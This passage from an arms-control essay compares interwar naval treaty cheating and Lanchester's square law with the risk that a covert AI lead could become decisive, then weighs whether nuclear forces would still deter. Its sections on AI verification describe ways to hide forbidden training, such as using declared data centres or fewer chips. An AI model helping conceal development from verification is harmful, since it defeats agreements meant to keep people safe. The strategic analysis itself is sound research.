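| Heavy cruisers, guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

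The Washington treaty allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of carriers each. Neither country accepted the 1930 totals.

Only the United States, Britain and France signed the second London treaty, in 1936. It did not limit total tonnage. According to NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it kept battleships to 35,000 tons and reduced their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937, and Japan did not.

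Britain had made a separate bargain with Germany in June 1935. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) accepted a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. Germany could have 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to parity after giving notice and discussing it.

### Checking without inspectors

None of these treaties provided for inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar arms treaties, found no sign that the negotiators had considered them. Governments relied on each other's good faith, and a violation traditionally released the other parties from their obligations as soon as they detected it.

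Under the Washington treaty, each power also told the others the displacement and main dimensions of every new capital ship and carrier, and when it laid the keel and completed the ship. The 1936 treaty went further and required governments to send full details at least four months before laying a keel.

Navies apparently checked these reports through their attachés, the officers posted to embassies. An attaché could count battleships fairly easily but could not weigh them. The treaties measured "standard displacement", which included the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. No ship was ever in that condition, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out, so even someone who could measure how deep a ship sat in the water had to guess how much fuel to subtract.

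The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found far more violations of the Treaty of Versailles than of the naval treaties, even though Allied inspectors worked in Germany. It explained the difference by saying that the victors had imposed Versailles, whereas the naval powers had negotiated their limits and wanted most of them. That is plausible, but inspectors also find violations that attachés miss, so the naval treaties may have been violated more often than the comparison suggests.

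### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out why a modest advantage in numbers can be decisive when every ship can fire at every enemy ship. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose one fleet has A ships, each of which destroys a enemy ships per hour, and the other has B ships, each of which destroys b per hour. Then each fleet shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other:

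dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes their right-hand sides equal, so aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If this quantity is positive at the start, only the second fleet can be wiped out. A fleet's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. The number is squared because a larger fleet fires more shells and spreads the enemy's fire across more targets.

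If ships are equally good, fighting strength grows with the square of their number, so a ratio of 5 to 3 in ships becomes 25 to 9 in strength. After the scrapping that the 1930 treaty required, the United States had 15 capital ships and Japan had nine. In a fight to the finish, the Americans would destroy all nine Japanese ships and lose only three, leaving them with 12 (15² − 9² = 12²).

If Japan secretly added 10 per cent to its fleet, its fighting strength would rise by 21 per cent, because strength grows with the square of fleet size and 1.1² is 1.21. In the nuclear exchange calculation, by contrast, a hundred hidden warheads reduced a large force's ability to retaliate by only 0.4 per cent. But Japan's fleet would still be much weaker, with a strength of about 10.9 against its opponent's 25. The extra 10 per cent could decide a battle only if something else had already made the two fleets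 nearly equal in strength.

### Japan's demand for 70 per cent

Japanese planners intended to sink part of the American fleet with submarines and night torpedo attacks as it steamed thousands of kilometres across the Pacific to Japanese waters. At the 60 per cent ratio, Japan would have nine capital ships to the United States' 15, so it would have to sink six before the main battle to make the numbers equal. At 70 per cent, it would have ten or eleven and would have to sink only four or five.

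The Japanese navy had wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one since about 1907, before Lanchester published his law. Its planners assumed that an attacker needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be above that threshold if Japan were held to 60 per cent, at 67 per cent larger, but below it if Japan had 70 per cent, at 43 per cent larger. Under the square law, a ratio of 5 to 3.5 becomes 25 to 12.25, so 70 per cent would give Japan about half the American fighting strength, compared with just over a third at 60 per cent.

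A small violation could matter a great deal in such a war. Suppose Japan sank five American capital ships on the way, leaving ten to fight nine Japanese ships. If fleet strength is measured by the square of the number of ships, the Americans would still have the advantage, by 100 to 81. But if Japan had secretly built 10 per cent more ships, the ratio would be 100 to 98, and either side could win.

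Japan nevertheless accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage in 1922. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* estimates that Japan had 55 per cent of the American capital ships at the start of the talks but only 18 per cent of American economic output. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that mutual limits could help Japan by holding down an American fleet that Japan could not match. But the president of Japan's naval staff college, who was also at the talks, thought American industrial power was a reason for Japan to be as strong as possible before a war began, since the United States could go on building ships indefinitely.

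In 1930 Japan came close to getting the 70 per cent ratio it wanted. The London limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines add up to 367,050 tons for Japan and 526,200 for the United States, a ratio of 69.8 per cent. Japan's heavy cruiser limit was only 60 per cent of the American one, but the United States agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly. It would have 150,000 tons of them in 1935, so Japan's 108,400 tons would be 72 per cent of the American total that year.

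### Where the law fits naval battle badly

The square law explains why admirals worried about ratios better than it predicts battles. MacKay reports that it fits detailed records of past battles rather poorly. One analysis of many battles implies that fighting strength grows with roughly the 0.7th power of numbers, not the square. Adding 10 per cent to a fleet would then raise its strength by only about 7 per cent. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes much of the gap between Lanchester models and recorded battles to chance.

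Most of that evidence comes from fighting on land. Lanchester thought his equations suited naval battles better, because gunners at sea aim at particular ships and there are no trenches to shelter in. But naval battles involve few ships, so a single lucky hit can greatly affect the result. In May 1941 the German battleship Bismarck blew up the British battlecruiser Hood within ten minutes of the first shots.

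The square law fit battles between aircraft carriers less well, because the side that found the other first could destroy several ships before they struck back. At Midway in June 1942, Japan had four carriers to the United States' three, an advantage of 16 to 9 under the square law, but it lost all four and sank one American carrier.

Navies also had tasks other than fighting fleet battles. Naval Gazing (2019) explains that Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect merchant ships across its empire. Those cruisers would rarely fight together, so the square of their number is a poor measure of how well they could protect shipping. A few overweight German or Japanese ships could be dangerous as raiders even if they added almost nothing to the strength of a battle fleet.

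### The hidden tonnage

The known cheating consisted mainly of building ships heavier than their owners declared. The figures below are standard displacement in tons.

| Ships | Declared | Actual (approximate) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian Zara-class heavy cruisers | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| Japanese Takao-class heavy cruisers | 9,850 | 11,350 | 15% |
| Japanese Mogami-class cruisers | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |
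| German battleship Bismarck | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

In 1936 Britain discovered by accident that Italy had understated a cruiser's displacement, according to a post in *WWII*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board. The Zara-class Gorizia had gone into dry dock at Gibraltar for urgent repairs after an explosion, and British naval constructors could tell from the shape of her hull that she was heavier than Italy had declared. Britain did not abandon the treaties over the discovery, and the tonnage limits expired at the end of that year anyway.

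Naval Gazing calls the Mogami class probably the worst violation of the tonnage limit. Japan had already used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it classed the four Mogamis as light cruisers and gave each fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Its designers planned for about 9,500 tons, while the government declared 8,500. The hulls then proved too weak, and strengthening them added most of the remaining excess weight. Foreign experts doubted the declared figure, but the full extent of the cheating came out only after the Second World War.

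Japan gained much more by legally rearming these ships after the treaties expired than it had from their hidden weight. It replaced their guns with 8-inch ones, which added four heavy cruisers to the twelve allowed by the 1930 treaty. If all 16 were equally good, the square law would make them 78 per cent stronger than the original twelve.

Germany told Britain that the Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons. By early 1937 some officers in British naval intelligence thought this was probably a lie, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, but their view was inconvenient for a government trying to appease Hitler. That July Britain signed a further agreement with Germany on ship limits and the exchange of building information (UK Parliament, *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom*, 1937). The ship's real size became clear only during the war.

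The tonnages show that not all the signatories honoured the naval treaties and that Germany built oversized capital ships, as prosecutors charged at Nuremberg. The 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrongly concluded that the signatories appeared to have complied, and it found no support for the charge against Germany.

The violations did little to change the balance of power, and Lanchester's law helps explain why. Under the law, a fleet's fighting strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each ship and to the square of the number of ships. Cheaters could hide extra weight, which made a ship more effective, but could hardly hide an extra battleship. If a Bismarck 17 per cent over the limit was 17 per cent more effective, her contribution to fighting strength rose by 17 per cent, whereas 17 per cent more ships would have added 37 per cent.

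### How the system ended

Japan ended the tonnage limits openly. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. At the London conference that began a year later, its delegates refused to discuss anything else until the United States and Britain accepted Japan's right to an equal fleet. Japan walked out when the two countries refused. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* likewise attributes the collapse to Japan's resentment of its lower status.

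The German agreement ended just as openly. Britain's naval minister told the House of Commons in 1935 that the German negotiators had asked Britain to accept their ratio "definitely and for all time" (Hansard (1935)). Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939, accusing Britain of encirclement (WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied that neither side had the right to end the agreement alone (WW2DB's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*).

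Withdrawal also added far more tonnage than cheating had. The four Takaos and four Mogamis together displaced about 17,000 tons more than Japan declared, even counting two Mogamis that it finished after the limits expired. The battleship Yamato, which Japan began in 1937 when no treaty bound it, displaced about 64,000 tons, 29,000 more than the old limit for a battleship. Japan also built a sister ship.

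From the late 1920s, American officers believed that Japan was secretly fortifying the Pacific islands it held under a League of Nations mandate. A few inspections might have settled the matter, but hardly any foreigners could visit the islands. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found nothing in Japanese records to support the officers' belief. According to the study, the belief still helped convince Americans that Japan would not keep its promises.

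Open withdrawal clearly did more to end the system than secretly exceeding the tonnage limits did. This case does not show whether large secret violations would have been harmless, because no country is known to have hidden a capital ship. A single case is also not enough to separate the weaknesses of the treaties from the ambitions of the governments that left them. Japan and Germany wanted to expand, and inspectors alone would not have changed that.

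### What stood in for retaliation

Battleships took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond to a violation and so provided much of the protection that assured retaliation provided later. The Washington treaty let a power lay the keel of a replacement battleship three years before the old one was due to be retired, which was roughly how long building took. By the late 1930s, it took closer to four years. Shipyards were also hard to hide. Japan screened the Yamato so well that foreign navies badly underestimated her size, but they still knew Japan was building battleships.

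Suppose Japan had secretly begun a tenth capital ship in the early 1930s, and the United States had noticed a year later and begun one of its own. If each took four years to build, Japan would have had its extra ship for one year before the American one joined the fleet. During that year Japan's fighting strength would have been 100 instead of 81, against 225 for the United States, so the United States would have stayed well ahead despite starting late.

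Equal fleets had no such margin. France and Italy were each allowed enough tonnage for five of the largest capital ships. If one had secretly built a sixth, it would have had an advantage of 36 to 25 until the other caught up.

Distance protected the American and Japanese homelands, and Article XIX of the Washington treaty added to that protection. It barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or strengthening existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii, Singapore or the main Japanese islands. A fleet far from a well-equipped base cannot easily repair its ships or stay long, so a slightly larger Japanese navy would still have struggled to threaten California. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, concluded that the treaty had made the American and Japanese home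 territories secure.

This security did not cover everything the powers cared about. The ban on bases also left Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific, as Weapons and Warfare notes. The Philippines and Hong Kong were exposed, much as America's allies in Europe would later be to Russia's 9M729 missile.

The treaties also let governments match new construction. Under the 1930 treaty, a party that felt threatened by an outside power's new ships could exceed its own limits, and the other parties could then make proportionate increases. The 1936 treaty had a similar clause for oversized ships, which a party could use after three months of consultation. Both clauses applied to building by countries outside the treaty, so they offered no special remedy against a member that cheated.

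In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Without waiting for proof, the United States, Britain and France used a clause in the 1936 London Naval Treaty to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. That was a sensible response to missing information, although the new limit was still 19,000 tons below the actual displacement of Japan's Yamato.

All of this depended on a government being willing to build ships. The United States stayed well below its treaty limits for years, and according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, this shortfall was the only thing that significantly affected the Pacific naval balance before the mid-1930s. When Japan demanded parity, the American public was so opposed to rearmament that Washington could not credibly threaten to outbuild Japan. Missile submarines already at sea, by contrast, can retaliate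 whether or not a legislature votes for new ships after a rival cheats.

A slow response can also give the other side a reason to attack early. In 1940 Congress finally ordered an enormous fleet. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan therefore had a reason to act before the new ships were ready, and it attacked in December 1941. An AI agreement that relied on time to respond might have the same weakness.

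## The case that AI has no equivalent of assured retaliation

Some writers on AI argue that a country could turn a small covert AI gain (capability developed in secret beyond what an agreement allows) into a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals or even disarm them. An extra battleship took years to build and did nothing to speed up the shipyards, but they fear that a secret lead in AI would come sooner and that the AI would then help extend it. On this view, the victims of AI cheating might have no effective response, whereas missile submarines let the nuclear powers retaliate whatever the other side had hidden.

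### The first statement of the worry

Carl Shulman was the first to treat this problem as one of arms control. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) started from a prediction that several commentators had already made, that software at least as capable as skilled people would design its own successors so quickly that humans would have no time for long deliberation. This is called an intelligence explosion. The paper discussed how regulating such software would differ from regulating nuclear weapons.

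Shulman and Armstrong (2011) worried more about the speed of research than about AI weapons themselves. They thought a country slightly behind in drones could still deter attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state that began an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals might be many generations of technology ahead by the time they began theirs. Shulman and Armstrong doubted that any one generation would decisively beat the one before it, but thought a lead of many generations might let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

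A government that discovers a nuclear treaty violation can still punish it, because the violator remains vulnerable. But a state that had secretly gone through an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any later sanctions. The United States could safely take eleven years to deal with Russia's 9M729 missile, but in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario a much shorter delay could be fatal.

### How a small lead could become a large one

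AI can speed up AI research, and developers can copy a finished model cheaply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which each new system does more of the research than the last, and the developer can run many copies of it at once. If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Developers can also use better software in research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

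New ideas tend to get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the supply of AI labour grows fast enough to compensate. Economists summarize this balance as *r*, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress would accelerate if *r* were above 1 and fade if it were below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months.

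A short lead would matter far more if AI progress sped up. Suppose the efficiency of AI systems doubles every six months and a rival is three months behind. The leader's systems are about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival is still three months behind, the leader is five doublings ahead, and its systems are 32 times as efficient.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) agrees that self-improvement would widen a lead of a few months over a rival. But he shows that the most explosive growth in these models requires the time per improvement cycle to shrink towards zero. This matters for Shulman and Armstrong's argument because shorter cycles fit more generations into the same lead. The largest training runs now take three months or more, so a three-month lead is at most about one generation. If each cycle took a week,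 it would be 13.

### The four premises applied to AI

Harold Brown argued for tolerating small violations on the assumption that the means of retaliation would survive whatever the cheater had hidden. Against a covert AI gain, a country could fall back on its nuclear forces, its own AI project or economic sanctions. Whether AI could undermine nuclear forces is disputed. The AI project looks more exposed, because it depends on large data centres in known places and has no obvious equivalent of a submarine at sea. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could make a modest lead in cyberspace decisive.

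Once a country has a large nuclear arsenal, extra warheads add little. Nobody has identified a similar point at which more AI capability stops being useful, and if AI speeds up research, each gain makes the next one easier. Returns could still fall sharply. Ord thinks rapid growth would probably end in a plateau, though perhaps far above today's level, and a follower could catch up once the leader reached it.

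A large violation is currently hard to hide because training the most advanced models takes big data centres that use a lot of power. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They propose six overlapping methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. But a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems.

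Better algorithms make concealment easier by reducing the number of chips needed. If a forbidden system needs 10,000 chips today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it will need about 1,100 in two years. A company could also make the forbidden advance inside a declared data centre, since developers use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them.

For nuclear weapons, analysts could at least estimate how much a cheater could hide and how much would change the outcome, but they can't estimate either with any confidence for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

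Time to respond is the most doubtful of the four. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) observes that monitors who detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning". Inspectors who find a hidden missile can watch its owner destroy it, but they could not be sure of finding every copy of a model.

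The response window might also be short. Suppose a secret project needs nine months to gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals need six months to mount an effective response. Monitors then have three months to detect the project, about as long as one large training run. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the catch-up time would not stay fixed.

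### Restraint when one side might win outright

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He borrows much from arms control, including its experience with inspections and espionage, but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. He argues that there might be no comparable basis for restraint if one country could win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI.

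He argues that if both countries expect a lead to be temporary, each gains from being warned about the other's progress. But if a large enough lead would be permanent, the trailing country still wants warning, while the leader would give away its advantage by providing it. Better monitoring technology would not solve this, because the leader would have no reason to let anyone install it.

Others think a lasting monopoly is a real possibility. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion. Some historical evidence links vulnerability to restraint. Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were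 vulnerable to each other. The Soviet Union had rejected the earlier Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the contrast with nuclear deterrence mathematical. Two countries race to deploy an AI system worth *V* to whoever is first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are:

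- for the country that deploys first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other country, −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and being first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not attack expects to lose nothing. If *π* is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and *D* is the loss from retaliation, a strike is worthwhile only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. With *I* at 1 and *π* at 0.5, the prize in the AI race has to be worth more than 2. In the standoff, it has to be worth more than 102 if *D* is 100, and more than 1,002 if *D* is 1,000. Tan concludes that the AI race has "no credible threat of a second strike".

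The result depends heavily on what Tan assumes will happen to a country that waits. In the AI race its rival deploys anyway, whereas in the standoff nobody attacks. If each country were confident that the other was also waiting, waiting would carry no penalty in the AI race either, and the two formulas would be identical. Tan's model therefore does not rule out restraint, but makes it depend on each side's confidence that the other is not about to deploy. A covert project would destroy that confidence.

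### Whether leads are growing in 2026

AI is doing more of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the AI share of approved code at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, AI completed about 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. Claude's judgement has improved too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched human researchers' choice of next step at difficult points in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

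Research does not speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. If AI did 26 per cent of the original work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35 per cent faster. If AI did 90 per cent instantly, research would be ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks that people still have to do could therefore speed up research more than all the code that AI already writes.

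Other companies' reports are harder to compare. Google has said that it uses AI in almost all its coding, technical design and generation of research ideas, though how much varies by task. That could be true of a company close to an intelligence explosion or of one whose engineers have a useful assistant.

Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. Computing power might also be a bottleneck. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion.

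This evidence makes the feared mechanism more plausible than it was in 2011, when it was almost entirely theoretical. But the evidence is about progress inside companies rather than the gaps between them. Showing that small leads grow would require a leader that steadily pulls away from competitors with similar resources, and the available comparisons mostly show short leads.

### Why a lead might not last or be worth much

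Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Outsiders have also been too pessimistic about companies that fell behind. In an August 2026 forecast, FutureSearch described Google as far behind the leading language models. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available in October, five months before the earliest date in FutureSearch's range.

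These leads are short partly because companies sell their models and competitors can study them, which a government hiding a project would not allow. Espionage might partly offset this secrecy. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project, and Hatz describes an earlier paper by Ord which argues that even that level of secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind. Because models are easy to copy, stealing a finished one would save a country years of work, although it would still need enough chips to run the model.

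A better AI system also has to produce something that changes the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. Even if AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, a country would still need factories, materials and crews to field 100,000 of them. Rivals could watch much of that work by satellite, so they might have time to respond even if they had missed the original research.

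Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single step in AI capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. Shulman and Armstrong had already accepted this, but they feared a rival many steps ahead. A better answer to them is that progress has been steady. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that, given the trend so far, a sudden jump large enough to catch a rival unawares would be surprising. However, an intelligence explosion would break that trend, so the trend is weak evidence that one will not happen.

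The point about production is the strongest of these replies, but it applies best to a conventional military build-up and much less to cyberattacks, which need no new factories. The four-month lag is reassuring only while progress continues at roughly its present speed. If progress were ten times faster, four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's rate.

### What this would mean for verification

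If small leads in AI grow into decisive ones, monitors would have to find much smaller violations than they had to under START. A few hidden missiles were tolerable because they could not decide a war, but one undetected AI project might produce a decisive lead.

Monitors would also have to find the violation earlier. Daley wants checks during training, rapid inspections of suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance. If a developer could make the forbidden advance with chips it had declared, inspectors would need to know something about how those chips were used as well as how many there were. That information is often a company's most valuable secret and may also be a military one.

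Daley expects this to cause a vicious circle. Fear of espionage leads governments to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Under START, the United States could safely trade away its demand to monitor Soviet rocket-motor plants because its submarines were safe at sea whatever those plants produced. A government without an equivalent of those submarines could not make such a trade as easily in an AI agreement.

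## Whether existing nuclear forces limit what a covert AI lead could win

An AI agreement may not need its own equivalent of missile submarines, because existing submarines could still deter a country with a secret AI lead. A nuclear-armed country that fell behind in AI could still destroy its rival's cities, so the rival could not safely use its lead to invade or disarm it. On this view, an undetected AI project might enrich its owner and strengthen its army, but would not give it a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

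The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case for this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They repeated it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose podcast often covers AI.

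### What nuclear retaliation would and would not deter

Fearon's main example is North Korea. The American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy, yet the two countries cannot safely invade it or make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. AI would make a country stronger in a non-nuclear war, but it would not make the country's leaders any more willing to lose a city.

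The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only what a government would risk nuclear war to keep, such as its territory, its political survival and its nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize marginal territory from a nuclear opponent, and expects it to make propaganda and subversion worse. Nuclear threats are also little use against a rival that takes over export markets and draws away allies year by year, because no single step is worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy replies that sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have rarely forced nuclear powers to give way on important matters. But North Korea is poor and isolated even though its nuclear weapons protect its government from invasion, and American or Chinese leaders would regard a decline to that position as a disaster.

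### The case that AI could enable a disarming strike

Nuclear retaliation limits what an AI lead could win only if enough weapons would survive a first strike. Long before the current AI boom, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubted that enough would. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and repeated the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. In 2017 they argued that missiles had become much more accurate since the Cold War, which makes silos easier to destroy and lets an attacker use smaller warheads.

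In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) says he thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for a disarming strike. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes a surprise attack in peacetime, when bombers are at their airfields, mobile launchers are in garrison and only a few submarines are at sea. The attacker would have to find those submarines, hit everything else before the defender could launch it, and shoot down whatever survived.

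The evidence for such large savings is thin. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale thinks this is possible for many components, such as star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is facing. One can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Savings that large are plausible for small electronics, but less so for rocket engines and launch sites.

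### Finding submarines

An attacker would gain most from finding submarines. In the earlier exchange calculation, sinking all of them cut the large force's retaliation from 736 warheads to 16. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could combine many faint signals, including sound, surface wakes that radar satellites can sometimes detect, and the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale would add satellite lasers that can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather.

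Detecting a submarine once is not enough to destroy it, because it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. Pimpale therefore thinks the attacker would need underwater drones to follow each submarine. Winter-Levy objects that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. The defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. It could also keep its submarines in guarded waters near home, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon relays a suggestion to put them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy could follow.

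Magnetic detection also has a physical limit. The disturbance from a hull weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would reach only ten times as far, and natural magnetic noise might prevent even that.

A network to watch the whole ocean would take years to build and be hard to hide. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation only in 2028. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

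That forecast could be wrong if AI greatly speeds up science. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, while the United States would still be introducing Columbia-class submarines designed to serve for decades. They also note that researchers are using AI to look for higher-temperature superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. A developer might make such a discovery inside a data centre without outsiders noticing, but its country's navy would still have to manufacture the detectors and spread them across the ocean, which would take longer and be easier to see.

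However, a defender can evidently be vulnerable for years before it responds. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Austin Long and Brendan Green, also cited by Winter-Levy, found that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the Americans never came close to being able to sink the whole fleet at once.

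### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are a better target for AI. Winter-Levy says that American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and that AI could search it for launchers. This might require no new satellites, so a rival might not know that anything had changed. Searching existing data is probably the easiest way for a covert AI gain to weaken retaliation.

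The benefit depends on how recently the attacker saw each launcher. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers across 50 square kilometres, as in the earlier calculation, the attacker needs about 56 warheads for one launcher. If the warhead arrives ten minutes after the last sighting, the attacker needs about six. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples both warhead counts. Launchers that have to stay on roads would be easier to hit.

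Defenders have cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite a study by Thomas MacDonald, who suggests hanging nets over roads, building decoys and, in a crisis, attacking the enemy's satellites. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the US Army academy's Modern War Institute, suggests that a defender could also use AI to insert fake images into an enemy's satellite data.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gives some idea of how hard a disarming nuclear strike would be. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes American drones searching for hidden missiles and drones, which Iranian crews were trying to fire before they were found. Both sides used AI, and the hunt went on for months. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find every nuclear launcher in minutes, in countries with much better air defences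 than Iran's.

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that combining the data well enough for such a strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic computer could do it in time. Fearon largely agrees, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Problems that are intractable to solve exactly can often be approximated well, so Geist's argument does not rule out an AI that finds most of the launchers, though it is more persuasive against one that has to find all of them.

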